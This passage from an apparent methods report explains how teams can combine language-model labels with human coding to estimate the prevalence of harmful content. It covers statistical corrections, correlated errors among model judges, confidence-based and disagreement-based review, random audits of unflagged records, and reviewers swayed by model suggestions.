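The 10,000 human labels would give an unbiased estimate without any model, so the model's labels help only by narrowing the margin of error. With this model, they narrow it slightly, from 0.32 percentage points to 0.30. The method helps most when the model is rarely wrong, and here its mistakes are nearly as common as harmful posts. Giving the model's labels about half their usual weight reduces the margin to 0.26.

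Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, allows a team to choose some kinds of record more often than others, provided it knows each record's chance of selection. A record that nobody codes keeps the model's label, and the others get an adjusted one:

adjusted label = model label + (human label − model label) / chance of selection

Suppose the team again codes 10,000 posts, but picks 1,500 at random from the flagged posts and 8,500 from the unflagged ones. Each unflagged post had about a 1 in 114 chance of being picked, so each miss the coders find adds 114 to the count of flagged posts. Each false alarm subtracts 22, since flagged posts had about a 1 in 22 chance. The coders should find about 78 misses and 675 false alarms, which again corrects the count from 32,900 flagged posts to an estimate of about 27,000 harmful ones.

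| How people choose the 10,000 posts, and how the team uses them | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| At random, human labels only | 0.32 |
| At random, plus the model's labels | 0.30 |
| At random, plus the model's labels at about half weight | 0.26 |
| 1,500 flagged and 8,500 unflagged, with weights | 0.21 |

The team would have to code about 22,000 random posts to get a margin of 0.21 from human labels alone. The model therefore saves more than half of the human work, mainly because the team can use its labels to choose which posts to code. The team can also use the adjusted labels in later analyses, such as a regression that compares harm across languages or months.

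Both methods treat the human labels as correct. On ModerationBench's random posts, the two coders at first disagreed on more posts than they finally judged unsafe, so a correction based on one coder's labels could be far off. The statistical margins above don't include this error.

### How the choice of model can change a conclusion

Teams often want to know whether a harm is more common in one group or period than another. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often model labels lead to wrong answers to such questions. They took 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies, labelled the texts with 18 models and several prompts, and used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the largest models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about half the time. More of these mistakes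 came from missing real differences than from finding false ones.

A model's accuracy only modestly predicted the risk. Mistakes were most common where the true result was close to the threshold of statistical significance, with error rates near 70%. Prompt style explained less than 1% of the variation in risk that the researchers could account for, and no style was reliably safer. But different prompts and models gave different answers to the same question, so a researcher who tried several could pick the answer they wanted. With the models and prompts in the study, a researcher could produce a false finding for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and a significant result in the opposite direction for 68% of the real differences.

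People who report on harm have similar choices. A company wanting to show that its chatbot had become safer could try several judges and publish the results from whichever one showed the steepest decline in harm. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

They also found that using 100 human labels and no model labels kept the rate of false findings at about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a related method brought false findings down to the intended level, but they also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. This is expected, because accurate margins of error are wide when the human sample is small. A team that must not miss a growing harm may therefore need many more human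 labels than a team that only wants to avoid false alarms.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Most of the tasks also had nothing to do with harm. But even with more accurate models, a few systematic errors can easily hide a small difference between groups or create a false one.

### Sending the least confident labels to people

If people can't read everything the model flags, or want to catch some of what it misses, they need a rule for choosing records. One common rule is to review the records whose labels the model is least confident about. Hu tested this rule on about 1,400 items from seven public safety collections, half of them harmful. Each model chose "flag" or "do not flag", and Hu measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen answer.

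When people labeled the half of the items each model was least confident about, every model had a lower error rate on the remaining half than on the full set, but the size of the drop varied widely. The error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2 9B. Confidence was a poor guide to mistakes for OLMo 2 7B, which missed more than half of the harmful items and still got about a quarter of the remaining labels wrong.

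All six general models were overconfident. Hu largely corrected this by rescaling each model's confidence with a single number, which shrank the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Rescaling keeps the items in the same order, so it makes no difference to a team that always reviews the least confident half. It helps a team with a rule such as "review anything below 90%", because labels with 90% confidence are then right about 90% of the time.

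The method would probably work less well on oversight data than these results suggest. Half of a million records is far more than most teams could read. Half the items in Hu's test were harmful, and where harm is rare, most of the uncertain records may be harmless. The models tested were mostly small, and some newer ones don't reveal their probabilities. A team can ask those models for a confidence score from 1 to 10, but in Hu's test these scores were worse than the probabilities at picking out mistakes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) instead trains a separate program to predict when a moderation model will be wrong, and sends those cases to people if the expected saving justifies the cost of review.

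A model's agreement with itself is a weaker signal. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had models answer the same questions 50 times. In one comparison on difficult science questions, about half of the highly consistent answers were wrong. Hu found that agreement among five repeated answers was worse than the probabilities at identifying mistakes.

### Sending disagreements between models to people

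Another rule is to run several models and send people only the records on which the models disagree. Omni-SafetyBench used a version of this rule, with people settling split votes. *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on computer code with three models. When the models sorted code into five fixed categories, a third of the cases went to people, and 91.5% of the labels accepted without review were correct. When the models could invent new categories, two-thirds went to people, and 83.6% of the accepted labels were correct. This suggests caution in using the rule on incident reports, which often describe something new.

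The rule fails when the models make the same mistake, because they then agree and nobody looks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each miss 33% of the 27,000 harmful posts in the earlier example. If their misses were independent, they would share about 2,900 of them, and the posts they labeled differently would include two-thirds of each model's misses. If their misses had a correlation of 0.25, the value Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers about factual claims, they would share about 4,400, and the posts they labeled differently would include only half of each model's misses.

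Choosing models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs among 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that infer a model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors were less correlated between model families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation, so a second model that is different but less accurate may expose no more errors.

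Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it contradicts it. A standard formula converts the average correlation between their errors into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models at that correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong by the standard of 100 human annotators. A rule that sends items to a person only when models disagree would have missed those 29. Some of the 29 answers may be defensible, since the items come from a collection built to study disagreement between people.

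The same pattern appears in other tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes, so this weakness may persist as models improve.

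None of these tests used harm categories, but the safety judges in the audit of flagged outputs also tended to be wrong together.

Shared errors do less damage if a triage team reads every record that any model flags instead of using a vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. In the example with two models, this approach would cut the misses from 8,900 to 4,400, but the readers would also have to review both models' false alarms. In triage, the reduction in misses often justifies the extra false alarms, but it usually doesn't when a flag triggers automatic action.

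### Severity and random checks

Reading the most serious cases first also makes sense, but there is less evidence for using models' severity ratings to find them. Those ratings have been among the models' weakest labels, as the tests on patients' complaints and on replies to suicidal users showed. A team can still use them to decide what to read first, but closing a record because a model rated it mild seems unwise.

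It is safer to vary the review rule by category. A team could read every possible sign of suicidal intent but only a sample of the insults. The gravest categories would then need a low score cutoff, whereas the study of "delusional spirals" used its highest cutoff for those categories to get precise counts.

Confidence, disagreement and severity all depend on the models' own output, so sorting by them can't reveal a harm that every model confidently misses. Only checking a random sample of the unflagged records can. In the example with 2.7% harmful posts, about 0.9% of the unflagged posts are harmful, so a person who read 1,000 of them would expect to find nine. That would put the number of missed posts between about 4,600 and 16,000, which is imprecise but enough to show that the filter misses many harmful posts.

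Rarer harms need much larger samples. When harm is ten times rarer, 1,000 unflagged posts would contain about one harmful post. Even if the reader found none, up to 0.3% of the unflagged posts could be harmful, or nearly 3,000 in a million. A team can improve its chances of finding missed harm by taking more of the sample from posts that scored just below the cutoff, as long as it records each post's chance of selection and still draws some from the rest. It can then use the same human labels to correct its counts. Yuan and colleagues similarly make regular checks on a random sample of the labels that all the models accepted.

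### Reviewers who see the model's label

All these designs assume that people will correct the model when it is wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled quotations from community discussions about subjects such as vaccination. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the workers' majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. Telling them the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

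The suggestions also changed the results. By majority vote, the workers applied "basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 quotations without suggestions and to 19 with them. GPT-4's average F1 against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels did not change. With suggestions, the workers were more confident but no faster. They failed the simple comprehension checks no more often, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change.

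Some of those changes may have been improvements, because people overlook things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) had annotators record what a text reveals about its author, such as being vegetarian. On items where people and a model had disagreed, the labels the original annotators had applied were usually correct, but for most attributes the annotators had missed many cases, often around half. The model had found some of these. Looking only at disagreements overstates how much the annotators missed, but the result still suggests that a model's labels are worth showing to people at some point.

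In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators saw the model's label only after recording their own. This order let them correct oversights while the researchers kept an independent human label to compare with the model's.

Triage makes this harder because reviewers know that a model flagged every record in the queue. If they wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms in the million-post example, they would label 7,400 harmless posts as harmful, and the filter's precision would appear to be more than 75% instead of 55%. Any correction based on their labels would also be wrong. A team can reduce this risk by mixing randomly chosen unflagged records into the queue and hiding which records were flagged. The team can also use the unflagged records to estimate how many harmful posts the filter misses.

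Schroeder and colleagues studied crowdworkers on a task with no clear right answers, and they suggest that people with specialist knowledge may be less swayed by the model's suggestions. The same might be true of trained coders with a precise codebook. A team can test this by showing the model's labels to only one of two groups of its own reviewers and comparing how many false alarms each group confirms.
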